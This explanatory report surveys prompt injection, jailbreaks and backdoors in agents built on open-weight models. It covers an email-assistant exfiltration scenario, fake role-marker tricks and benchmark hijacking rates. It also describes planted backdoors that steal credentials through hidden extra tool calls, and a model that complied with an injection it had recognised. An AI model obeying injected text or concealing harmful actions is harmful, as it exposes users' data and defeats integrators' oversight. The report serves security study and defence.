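# Prompt injection and agentic misuse flaws in products built on open models

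## Which flaws in an open model can outsiders exploit in someone else's product?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model should treat as material to work on, such as a web page to summarise, but the model follows it as an instruction. In a plain chatbot this produces a wrong or strange answer, while in an agent it can lead to an action. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user. The model in an agent writes a tool call, which is text that names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software, not the model, then sends the email or runs the command.

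Many companies build such products on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) put downloads of one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at over three million a month. Nobody can recall those copies. Customers of a closed model go through the developer's own interface, and the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model at any time, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point explains.

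The model developer trains the model and publishes the weights. An integrator builds a product on them, sometimes after training the model further on its own data, which makes its copy a derivative. The integrator may run the model itself or rent it from a host, a company that runs open models on its servers for others. The user relies on the finished product. An outsider is anyone, including a malicious user, who can send text to the product or leave text where the product will read it, but who doesn't control the product's copy of the model.

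### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who attacks and who suffers, though people often confuse them. In a jailbreak, someone gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, and any victim is usually someone outside the product, such as the target of a scam the model helped write.

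Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but its target is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the integrator places ahead of every conversation. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, gives three examples: extracting a confidential system prompt, making a support bot recommend a competitor, and getting a translation tool to write code. These attacks harm the integrator, even though a model's developer would have no reason to forbid a competitor's name or a few lines of code.

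In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into an email, a document or a web page and waits for an agent to read them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this agent hijacking when the agent then takes a harmful action. The victim of indirect injection is often the user, as the US standards institute notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025). *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gives an early example, in which a job applicant plants instructions in a résumé for an employer's screening software. The applicant may never have had access to that software.

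One text can be both a jailbreak and an injection. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its means, so a user who overrides a system prompt to get forbidden content has done both. If there is no system prompt or other person's request to override, the text can only be a jailbreak.

Developers try to settle conflicts between instructions by training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and text returned by tools has no authority. Damianakis and Psounis stress that this ranking summarizes several vendors' documents and is not a standard; vendors disagree, for example, about how much authority the model's own earlier replies have.

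### A test for sorting flaws

Whether a flaw in an open model endangers other people's products depends mainly on whether someone who does not control the deployed copy can use the flaw to harm the users or the integrator who rely on it. A flaw that only helps people misuse their own copies does not meet this condition.

Anyone can download an open model, examine it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. But these changes affect only the downloaded copy, and the model running in someone else's product stays the same.

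NIST distinguishes model control (the power to change parameters) from query access (the power to send the system prompts) and resource control (the power to alter documents or pages that the system will read). Someone who downloads an open model has model control over their private copy, but has at most query access, resource control, or both over a product built on that model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this attacker as one who may know the public model family but not the hidden prompts or the deployed weights, which will differ from the public ones if the integrator has trained the model further. The attacker can still use the downloaded copy to rehearse an attack.

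Companies that assess reports about their own AI products make a similar distinction. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time, and leaves jailbreaks out of its public safety programme. Microsoft's severity ratings for AI flaws class an injection as critical if it lets the attacker take another user's data, or act in that user's name, without any click from the victim. If the attacker only influences the output, Microsoft handles it as a content issue. The early 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted injections that change a victim's account and rejected jailbreaks in the finder's own session. The distinction can change, though. Google has since replaced those rules, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists both prompt injections and jailbreaks among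 the content issues that the new programme excludes.

### Bypassed refusals and memorised data

Most bypassed refusals are not flaws that outsiders can exploit in someone else's product. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and that people have already published thousands of open text models altered for that purpose. A person who runs the model can also easily switch off filters that sit outside it. A prompt that gets past the refusals gives such a person almost nothing new, and if the developer trains the next release to resist the prompt, the old weights remain in circulation.

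The same bypass has some value inside a hosted product, because the user cannot retrain the model or remove the filters, so refusals are a real barrier. The product also supplies computing power that the user may not own, and perhaps tools and data. If a pupil gets round the limits of a chatbot, the integrator who promised the school that those limits were firm has a problem, even though the pupil could have found an unrestricted model elsewhere. Hosts and integrators can also monitor use and close accounts, which nobody can do for downloaded copies. OpenAI still runs private bounty campaigns on jailbreaks that concern biological risks.

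Models can reproduce passages from their training data, but whether a product adds to the exposure depends on whose data it is. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports recovering examples from several training stages of open-weight models, which was easier because anyone who holds the weights controls exactly how text enters the model. The model developer's data is therefore exposed from the day the model is released, and a product built on the model adds no further exposure.

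The integrator's own training data is different because an outsider can reach it only through the product. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) explains that fine-tuning raises the risk because the datasets tend to be small and valuable, and because the differences between the tuned model and its public base give clues to their contents. A customer record that leaks this way easily passes the test. In a worse variant, whoever released the base model prepared it in advance to leak data from later fine-tuning. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), this method recovered up to 94.9% of the fine-tuning queries from one 32-billion-parameter model. That figure is an upper limit, since it applies to an attacker who already knows the opening words of every query and how many queries begin with each.

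### Injected instructions and unsafe tool calls

Indirect injection most clearly passes this test. The attacker needs no account, the victim does nothing unusual, and part of the cause is the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data. Injections are also already on the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 of them.

Overriding a product's system instructions becomes serious when the product holds other people's data or can act on shared systems. NIST gives the example of a user who gets an agent to run the user's own queries on the company's database. Without such access, the result may only be embarrassing, as when a support bot praises a rival. Users also commonly extract system prompts. NIST cites work in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and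 dataset. Yet Microsoft puts extraction out of scope, and under its 2025 rules, Google accepted it only where the prompt contained sensitive information.

Either kind of injection does damage through unsafe tool calls. CAISI added three such outcomes to a public test suite for agents: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a deceptive link to everyone the user was due to meet. The model writes the call and the product executes it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection that does little in a tightly confined agent can expose data or change systems in one with broad access to files and stored passwords. Agents also make harmful calls with no attacker present, by misreading an honest request, but these faults meet the test only if an outsider can cause them.

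### Behaviour planted in the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model before the product exists. The model works normally until a cue, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose.

The publisher of a model can be the attacker. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents built on two small open models to steal the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The agents did this by adding a tool call alongside the one the user had asked for. They made the extra call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test none of their replies to the user mentioned it. The larger model's average score on 18 benchmarks stayed level with the original's, so an integrator choosing a model by its scores would have seen nothing wrong. A monitor that inspected every tool call before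 execution caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. But every theft used the same command, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch others.

The attacker can also be a stranger who posts text on the public web, where a developer collects it for training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), of which 0.1% were planted. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger was a string that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, the largest agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the attacker also had to plant the trigger. The command almost never appeared on ordinary prompts. The planted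 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, which is a lot for one outsider to get into a training set, but some effect remained when the planted share was one part in 200,000.

Integrators cannot rely on their own fine-tuning to remove behaviours planted in an open model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later training erased some of these behaviours, left others partly or wholly intact, and rerouted the rest.

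Model poisoning counts as a flaw that outsiders can exploit, though it is an awkward case for any definition of an outsider because the publisher who poisons a model once controlled its weights. After the download, the publisher no longer controls the copy, and the harm falls on whoever runs it. Microsoft applies the same principle when it rates poisoning as critical if the model's output affects other users and low if it affects only the attacker.

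### A stranger writes to an email assistant

Email is a realistic setting, since Microsoft has issued a public vulnerability notice, CVE-2025-32711, for an emailed injection that could extract data from its 365 Copilot assistant. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it. They used two models, including the open-weight Phi-3-medium. Like any outsider, contestants could only write an email.

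Suppose an integrator downloads an open model, writes a system prompt, and connects tools for searching the user's mailbox and sending mail. A stranger then sends the user an email containing text meant for the assistant, but the text has no effect when it first arrives.

Later the user asks the assistant about a project. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop: the software gathers the prompts, may retrieve stored material, has the model produce a tool call, executes it, and feeds the result back for the next round. Here the search returns the ten most relevant emails, including the stranger's. (In the contest's harder levels, attackers also had to get their email into those ten.) The software then joins the system prompt, the question and the emails into one sequence using the chat template, a format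 whose special markers show the model which part is which. Under the instruction hierarchy, the emails have no authority.

The model nevertheless writes a call to the sending tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient and a profit forecast from a different email as the message. The call is well-formed, so the software executes it and sends the forecast from the user's own account.

The stranger never logged in, saw the assistant's output or altered its weights. Abdelnabi and colleagues also withheld the system prompt and the exact name of the sending tool, neither of which a private copy of Phi-3 would have revealed, and some contestants still succeeded.

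The Frontier Model Forum attributes the damage in this type of attack to the combination of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and communicating externally. If the assistant had no tool for sending messages, the stranger's text might still spoil the summary, but the forecast would stay in the mailbox. An assistant with that tool but no access to private data could still send a message in the user's name, which was all the contest's easier levels required.

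## Why do models obey instructions hidden in the data they read?

The stranger's email reached the assistant's model in the same stream of text as the user's question and the integrator's instructions. A language model has a single input, a sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Wang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary programs, which can receive different kinds of input through separate interfaces. CAISI treats agent hijacking as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data.

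### How separate messages become one sequence

The chat template joins the messages into one sequence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes an example for harmony, the template of the two gpt-oss models. The sequence opens with a system message that gives the date and sets how much the model should reason. The integrator's "developer" message comes next, asking for a friendly tone and describing a tool that looks up the weather. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label after each opening marker names the role. The sequence stops just after the opening of the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

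In the example, the model writes a few words of reasoning, then a message addressed to the weather tool with the city filled in, and finally a token that signals a call. The software around the model looks for that token, runs the tool and adds the result to the sequence as a tool message. OpenAI also publishes a small library that converts a list of messages labelled by role into one list of tokens.

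The software inserts the tool's output, so it can identify exactly which tokens came from the tool, but the model has only the markers to distinguish them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that nothing in the model's architecture separates the roles. System instructions and tool outputs pass through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network through which each token draws on earlier ones.

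A designer can't prevent text returned by tools from influencing the model's decisions, because an assistant that ignored a user's emails couldn't answer questions about them. Some legitimate tasks even require an agent to follow instructions it finds while working, such as those in a configuration file. The model therefore has to learn in training whose instructions to follow.

### From a misread sentence to an executed call

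Suppose one of the retrieved emails contains a sentence from a stranger, phrased as a command. The software places the email between tool markers, and the model computes an internal representation of every token. Ideally, this representation reflects who wrote the text. If the representation of the stranger's sentence instead closely resembles that of a user request, the model will most likely respond as if the user had made the request. A reasoning model may first write a plan that includes carrying out the command.

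From that point on, the agent works as designed, and the stranger has to supply very little of the tool call. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that the tool descriptions and calling conventions are usually already in the sequence, so the injected text only has to steer the model towards using them. This helps explain how contestants in the email challenge succeeded without knowing the exact name of the sending tool. Unless someone has added a further check, the software that executes the call cannot determine which sentence led to it.

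### Training a model to rank its instructions

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It originally ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool messages, and OpenAI later inserted developer messages below system messages, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues recount in *IH-Challenge* (2026). In July 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini, an early model with this training, and concluded that system instructions were still not a security boundary, as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*.

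Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. At each role the model keeps Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, the responses that satisfy this role as well as the roles above it. If no such responses exist, the model ignores the conflicting instructions and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Read literally, the rule lets a web page add to a user's request. If the user asks for a summary of the page, and the page asks for an extra link at the end, a single response can satisfy both, so the model includes the link. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies a stricter rule, under which tool output supplies information but has no authority to add requirements or actions, even when the model could still complete the user's task. OpenAI also classes tool messages as untrusted, so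 the gap is more in the rule's wording than in OpenAI's policy.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI collected conversations in which messages from different roles conflict. It then trained the models to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user's.

Guo and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that score well. Each task combines a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. An attacking model fills the slot, tries its message on the model in training and revises it. A short program then checks whether the answer obeyed the high-ranking instruction. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that failures come from not following the ranking rather than from the difficulty of the task. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because a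 model could otherwise score well by refusing too much.

This training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a closed model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. OpenAI released the tasks, so developers of open models could use them too.

### How open models do in hierarchy tests

A hierarchy test gives a model conflicting instructions and checks which one it follows. For gpt-oss, OpenAI put a rule or a secret in the system or developer message, then used the user message to try to make the model break the rule or reveal the secret. The table shows scores for the two open gpt-oss models and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model; higher is better.

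| What the user's message tries to do | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Trigger a reply that the system message allows only on a secret condition | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Obtain a phrase that the system message forbids | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Obtain a phrase that the developer message forbids | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
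| Obtain a password in the system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Obtain a password in the developer message | 100% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The open gpt-oss models mostly scored below o4-mini, although they resisted known jailbreaks about as well. OpenAI concludes that developers who build on them may be less able to prevent jailbreaks with a system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. All six tests put the attack in the user's message, so they don't cover instructions inside tool results, where a stranger's email or web page would arrive.

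McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested both routes with 2,323 conflict scenarios. In some, the user asks for something that the system message forbids. In others, the user makes an innocent request, such as a summary of the latest emails, and a tool's output contains the conflicting instruction. In scenarios that involve an agent, simulated tools carry out the calls the model makes. Another 365 scenarios contain no conflict and test whether the model can do the task at all.

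Across 32 model configurations, the average score was 84.6% when the system message conflicted with the user and 69.6% when the user's request conflicted with tool text. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

These failures include hijackings, but also cases where an injected sentence changes the language of the model's answer. Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than they resisted that sort of interference. But the results mean an integrator can't assume that a model that scores well against hostile users will also cope with hostile documents.

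### Role confusion

A model may resist an injected instruction because it recognises that the text came from a tool, or because it recognises a familiar attack. Recognising familiar attacks doesn't help when the attacker finds a new wording. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that current models mostly recognise familiar attacks, and infer who wrote a text from how it sounds. They describe role markers as "a formatting trick that became the security architecture" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*).

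Ye and colleagues built role probes to measure how a model represents the role of a piece of text. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the activations. Because the passages were the same in every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

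They applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The passages that the model had written as reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers. So the style of the text affected the activations in the same way as the markers, and outweighed them when the two conflicted. In four open models, user-style text inside tool markers registered as user text with a probability of 76–88%, and as tool text with a probability of at most 20%. The later a token came, the less it registered as system text, even inside system markers.

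The researchers also linked these readings to behaviour. In one experiment, they took requests for harmful content and added text that imitated a model's private reasoning. Rewording that text to remove the imitation but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. In another, they tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a private file, using the same command but varying the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% when it registered most.

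The correlation is strong, but it is harder to show that role confusion causes the obedience. Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, reproduced the direction of the main results on gpt-oss-20b. He then tried to change the model's internal role signal without changing the text. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe measures barely affected the attacks, but so did pushing them in a direction he had built for the purpose, so the method was too weak to settle the question. Replacing the activations entirely cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much. He used only 16 harmful requests and presents the result as inconclusive.

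One of the original researchers replied that the experiment with the private file is the better evidence. The command never changed, so any hidden factor that affected both the probe readings and the success rate would have to behave very much like role itself. This argument is good for injected commands but weaker for imitated reasoning, where, as the researcher concedes, rewording changes many things at once.

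Role probes have also had some success as detectors. In exploratory tests on Qwen and Gemma models, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reported scores between 0.63 and 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are too low for a probe to serve as an alarm by itself.

### The same words in a tool result and a user turn

Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, followed up this work in *Role Boundary Plasticity* (2026), an informal series of about 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. In one comparison, he told Claude Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic, to ignore the question and reply with a harmless code phrase. The model obeyed in 0 of 6 attempts when the instruction was in a tool result, and in 6 of 6 when the same text was in a user turn.

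Six attempts are enough to show a big difference but not to measure a rate. Using the usual 95% interval, the true rate could be as high as about 46% after 0 of 6, and as low as 54% after 6 of 6. But if the position of the text made no difference, a split this complete would occur only about twice in a thousand such comparisons. Opus 5 therefore did distinguish the tool result from the user turn, and style can't be the reason, because the words were identical. Complying in the user turn was not a failure, since a user may ask for a code phrase.

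When Fisher surrounded an instruction in a tool result with fake role markers, Opus 5 followed it in about 33% of attempts with one marker format and 83% with another. All the attempts used the same instruction in the same setting, so the comparison is weak evidence about other injections.

In Fisher's tests of open models, 0 of 90 attempts succeeded against Gemma 3 4B, 80 of 90 against each of the gpt-oss models, and 30 of 32 against Nemotron 3 Nano. These figures call for caution because he had to correct four scoring and design errors, and some models detected that they were being tested. Qwen3.5 identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials and still complied 39 times, in some cases after reasoning that the evaluator wanted it to. Role confusion can't explain every failure, because in these cases the model had identified where the text came from.

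Another of his comparisons is relevant to the gap in the ranking rule. Models complied in 88.5% of 96 attempts when the injected text asked them to add a phrase to their normal answer, but in only 34.4% when it asked them to abandon that answer. An attacker would usually prefer to add a phrase, because an answer that looks normal doesn't alert the user.

### What is different about open models

Anyone can look up an open model's exact role markers, which in principle makes them easier to imitate. Whether an imitation works depends partly on the host's software. Each marker is a dedicated token. If the software handles outside text carefully, a marker typed into an email reaches the model as ordinary characters. Otherwise, the typed marker becomes a real one, and the model can treat part of the email as a higher-ranking message. It is unclear how much publishing the markers adds to the danger,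 since the imitation that worked best on Opus 5 copied the markers of another developer's model.

Publishing a template also leaves others to apply it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony template. It says customers of the common hosting services need not worry about this because the service does the formatting, but integrators who build their own software to run the model must do it themselves, which leaves room for error. Harmony uses separate system and developer roles for what most templates put in one role, so XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, part of a training toolkit's manual, explains gpt-oss separately.

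Pasting tool results into the user's turn would be an especially damaging mistake. Even a perfectly trained model would then obey a stranger's instructions in those results, because they would arrive with the user's authority. Opus 5, a closed model, showed this effect 6 out of 6 times. Any estimate of how often hosts and integrators make such mistakes, or how much a subtler mistake weakens an open model's resistance, would be conjecture.

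Integrators can also train an open model further, and there is good evidence that this can weaken refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers further trained seven chat models on harmless data using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. General collections of instructions and answers weakened refusal in 54 of 63 cases, while data for specific tasks mostly did not. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training on ordinary agent tasks made models better at those tasks but also more likely to carry out harmful ones.

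Both studies measured how models respond to harmful requests, not whether they follow instructions hidden in data. An injected command may look harmless, since forwarding an email is a normal task for an assistant, and a model can lose some of its refusals while still ranking some roles' instructions above others'. The same training could plausibly erode both, because a collection of instructions and obedient answers may contain few instructions that a model should ignore, but its effect on the ranking remains conjecture.

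Further training can also strengthen a model, as it did with GPT-5-Mini, and OpenAI notes that integrators can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. But the outcome is hard to predict. In the study of seven chat models, runs that differed only in their random starting point produced models whose rates of compliance with harmful requests varied by up to 26 percentage points. If the hierarchy is similarly unstable, integrators would have to test each derivative, because the developer's published scores would be a poor guide to its behavior.

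## How often are agents built on open models hijacked?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, hijacking rates for agents on open models ranged from zero to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. The open model Kimi K3 had hijacking rates of 0% and 35% in two parts of the same study. Agents on the best closed models usually resist hijacking better than agents on open models, although some closed models do worse than some open ones.

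These tests measure something closer to real damage than the hierarchy tests do. The tester plants an attacker's task in material the agent will read, then checks whether the agent carries it out.

### How AgentDojo counts a hijacking

Much of this work uses AgentDojo, a free test that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. Each setting has its own tools and ordinary user tasks. A run pairs one user task with one injection task, which is what the attacker wants done. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send money elsewhere.

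The agent calls tools to carry out the user's request and receives the planted text in a tool result. A short program then checks the final state of the simulated bank or mailbox and the record of tool calls. Each injection task has its own conditions for success (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 2026). The attack success rate is the share of runs that meet those conditions.

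An agent that starts on the attacker's task but fails to finish it counts as safe, so an agent can look secure because it is less capable. Similarly, in *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 3.2%, but a cost limit had cut its runs short. *INFUSE* warns against reading the figure as robustness. Measured rates also depend on how success is judged. Across all models, a language model acting as judge counted an average of 19.6% of INFUSE's attack runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%.

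AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, and a model can resist them while remaining vulnerable to others. In January 2025, CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, and the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British government testers then wrote new attacks using some of the workspace tasks and tried them on the rest. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks written for the workspace also worked in the other three settings.

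Success rates also vary widely between tasks. In *IterInject* (2026), which tested agents on four models from developers that publish weights, the average success rate was 53.7% in the banking setting and 11.1% in the workspace, probably because the banking injections look more like things a user would ask for. The user's wording also has an effect. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted banking requests by how much they left to the agent's discretion. Against an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defences, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the most to the agent, and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. An integrator whose assistant takes open-ended requests should therefore expect a higher attack success rate than the benchmark average.

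Hijackings also differ in how much harm they do. The average success rate was 57% across five injection tasks that CAISI grouped together. One task only made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another made it email the user's largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The ransom task succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that such a serious outcome shouldn't be ignored just because its success rate is low.

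### The US government's test of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents built on R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models that CAISI tested. In simulations, hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details.

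A ratio of 12 doesn't show how often agents are hijacked, because it could describe 60% against 5% or 0.12% against 0.01%. Press coverage of the full report gives some of the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says that DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model produced none.

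Both figures are second-hand and each covers a single task, so neither can be expected to match the overall ratio. The first gives a ratio of about nine to one. Both still suggest that the gap was large in absolute terms, not just as a ratio.

It is less clear whether the gap has to do with openness, because NIST doesn't say which US models made up the "frontier" average for hijacking. The full evaluation covered three closed US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4) and one open one (gpt-oss). If the average included gpt-oss, the more robust group contained an open model. If it didn't, the test compared open Chinese models with closed American ones, which also differed in developer and training. In Fisher's informal tests, most injections worked on both gpt-oss models, which gives some reason to doubt that gpt-oss would have matched GPT-5 or Opus 4.

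In the announcement, the Commerce Secretary also argued against foreign AI, calling reliance on it "dangerous and shortsighted". That advocacy is a reason to look for other evidence about DeepSeek, which a public contest later provided.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with several AI developers and the British and US government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

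In each scenario, contestants received a conversation in progress and filled in a gap in one email, file or web page. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Other scenarios involved coding agents, or agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

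In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had performed the action the attacker wanted, and a language model then scored the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10 on several points, such as whether it gave any sign of the attack. The attack had to score above 7 on every point. Dziemian and colleagues required this because users tend to read only the final reply, so they can miss a hijacking that the reply conceals. The other seven scenarios checked only the action.

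Requiring concealment lowers the reported rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check on the reply. That gives the contest's reported rate of 8.5%, the highest of any model. The closed Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate at 0.5%, and the open-weight Kimi K2 was in between at 4.8%.

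A count of scenarios gives a harsher picture. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced. DeepSeek faced only 29, because it can't process images and so couldn't take part in the screen-based scenarios. (The published analysis says in one place that it was broken in all 37, then gives the correct number.)

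Real attacks could succeed more or less often than these percentages suggest. Contestants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to cause, information few real attackers would have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But the rates average over contestants of very different skill and count attempts never submitted for judging as failures, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the average.

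Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its three models had some of the lowest rates, from 0.5% to 1.3%. Contestants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't favor or target a particular developer. The choice of scenarios could still have been biased, but Meta helped write them, and the British and US institutes also advised on the scoring.

### Rerunning the successful attacks

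After the contest, the organisers picked 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two more. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, and 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5.

The 53% can't be compared directly with the single-digit rates from the contest. The contest rates are successes as a share of all attempts, including the many that failed against every model. The rerun used only attacks that had already beaten at least one model, which makes a higher success rate likely.

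The selection also favoured attacks on weaker models. The organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, but some pairings had fewer or none. As a result, 344 of the attacks had originally worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 276 on Qwen3 VL and 44 on Opus 4.5. When the organisers reran the set on a model, they also kept the attacks that had already worked on it. About 67 attacks worked on Opus 4.5 in the rerun. Roughly a third or more of these came from its original 44, since those succeeded again at least half the time.

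The rerun is still useful for ranking models because nearly all of them faced the same attacks. The exceptions were models that can't process images, which faced 2,449 attacks. Attacks on Nova 1 Premier, a closed model from Amazon, succeeded 51% of the time, almost as often as those on Qwen3 VL. The success rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. For Kimi K2, it was 30% when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't.

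### Open models released in 2026

The newest open models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks well. In *AutoDojo*, attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no added defences succeeded less than 10% of the time overall. *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) reports success rates of 0.7% to 2.2% for three newer open models, about the same as for closed models.

The same study also tested near-target attacks, which aim for an outcome close to what the user wanted, but wrong. For instance, the agent might call the right tool with one detail changed. The goal of the usual injection is unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the results for AgentDojo, counting only cases in which the agent reached the planted text.

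| Model | Weights | Standard goal, one try | Near target, one try | Near target, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 0.7% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | closed | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

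On near targets, the open models were hijacked on the first attempt 11.9% of the time on average, compared with 7.5% for the closed models. But the rates vary more within each group than between the two averages, and Kimi K3's rate was less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When the near target was a harmful action and not just a wrong one, every model was hijacked less often, at rates between 1.4% and 5.7%, though the open models still did somewhat worse.

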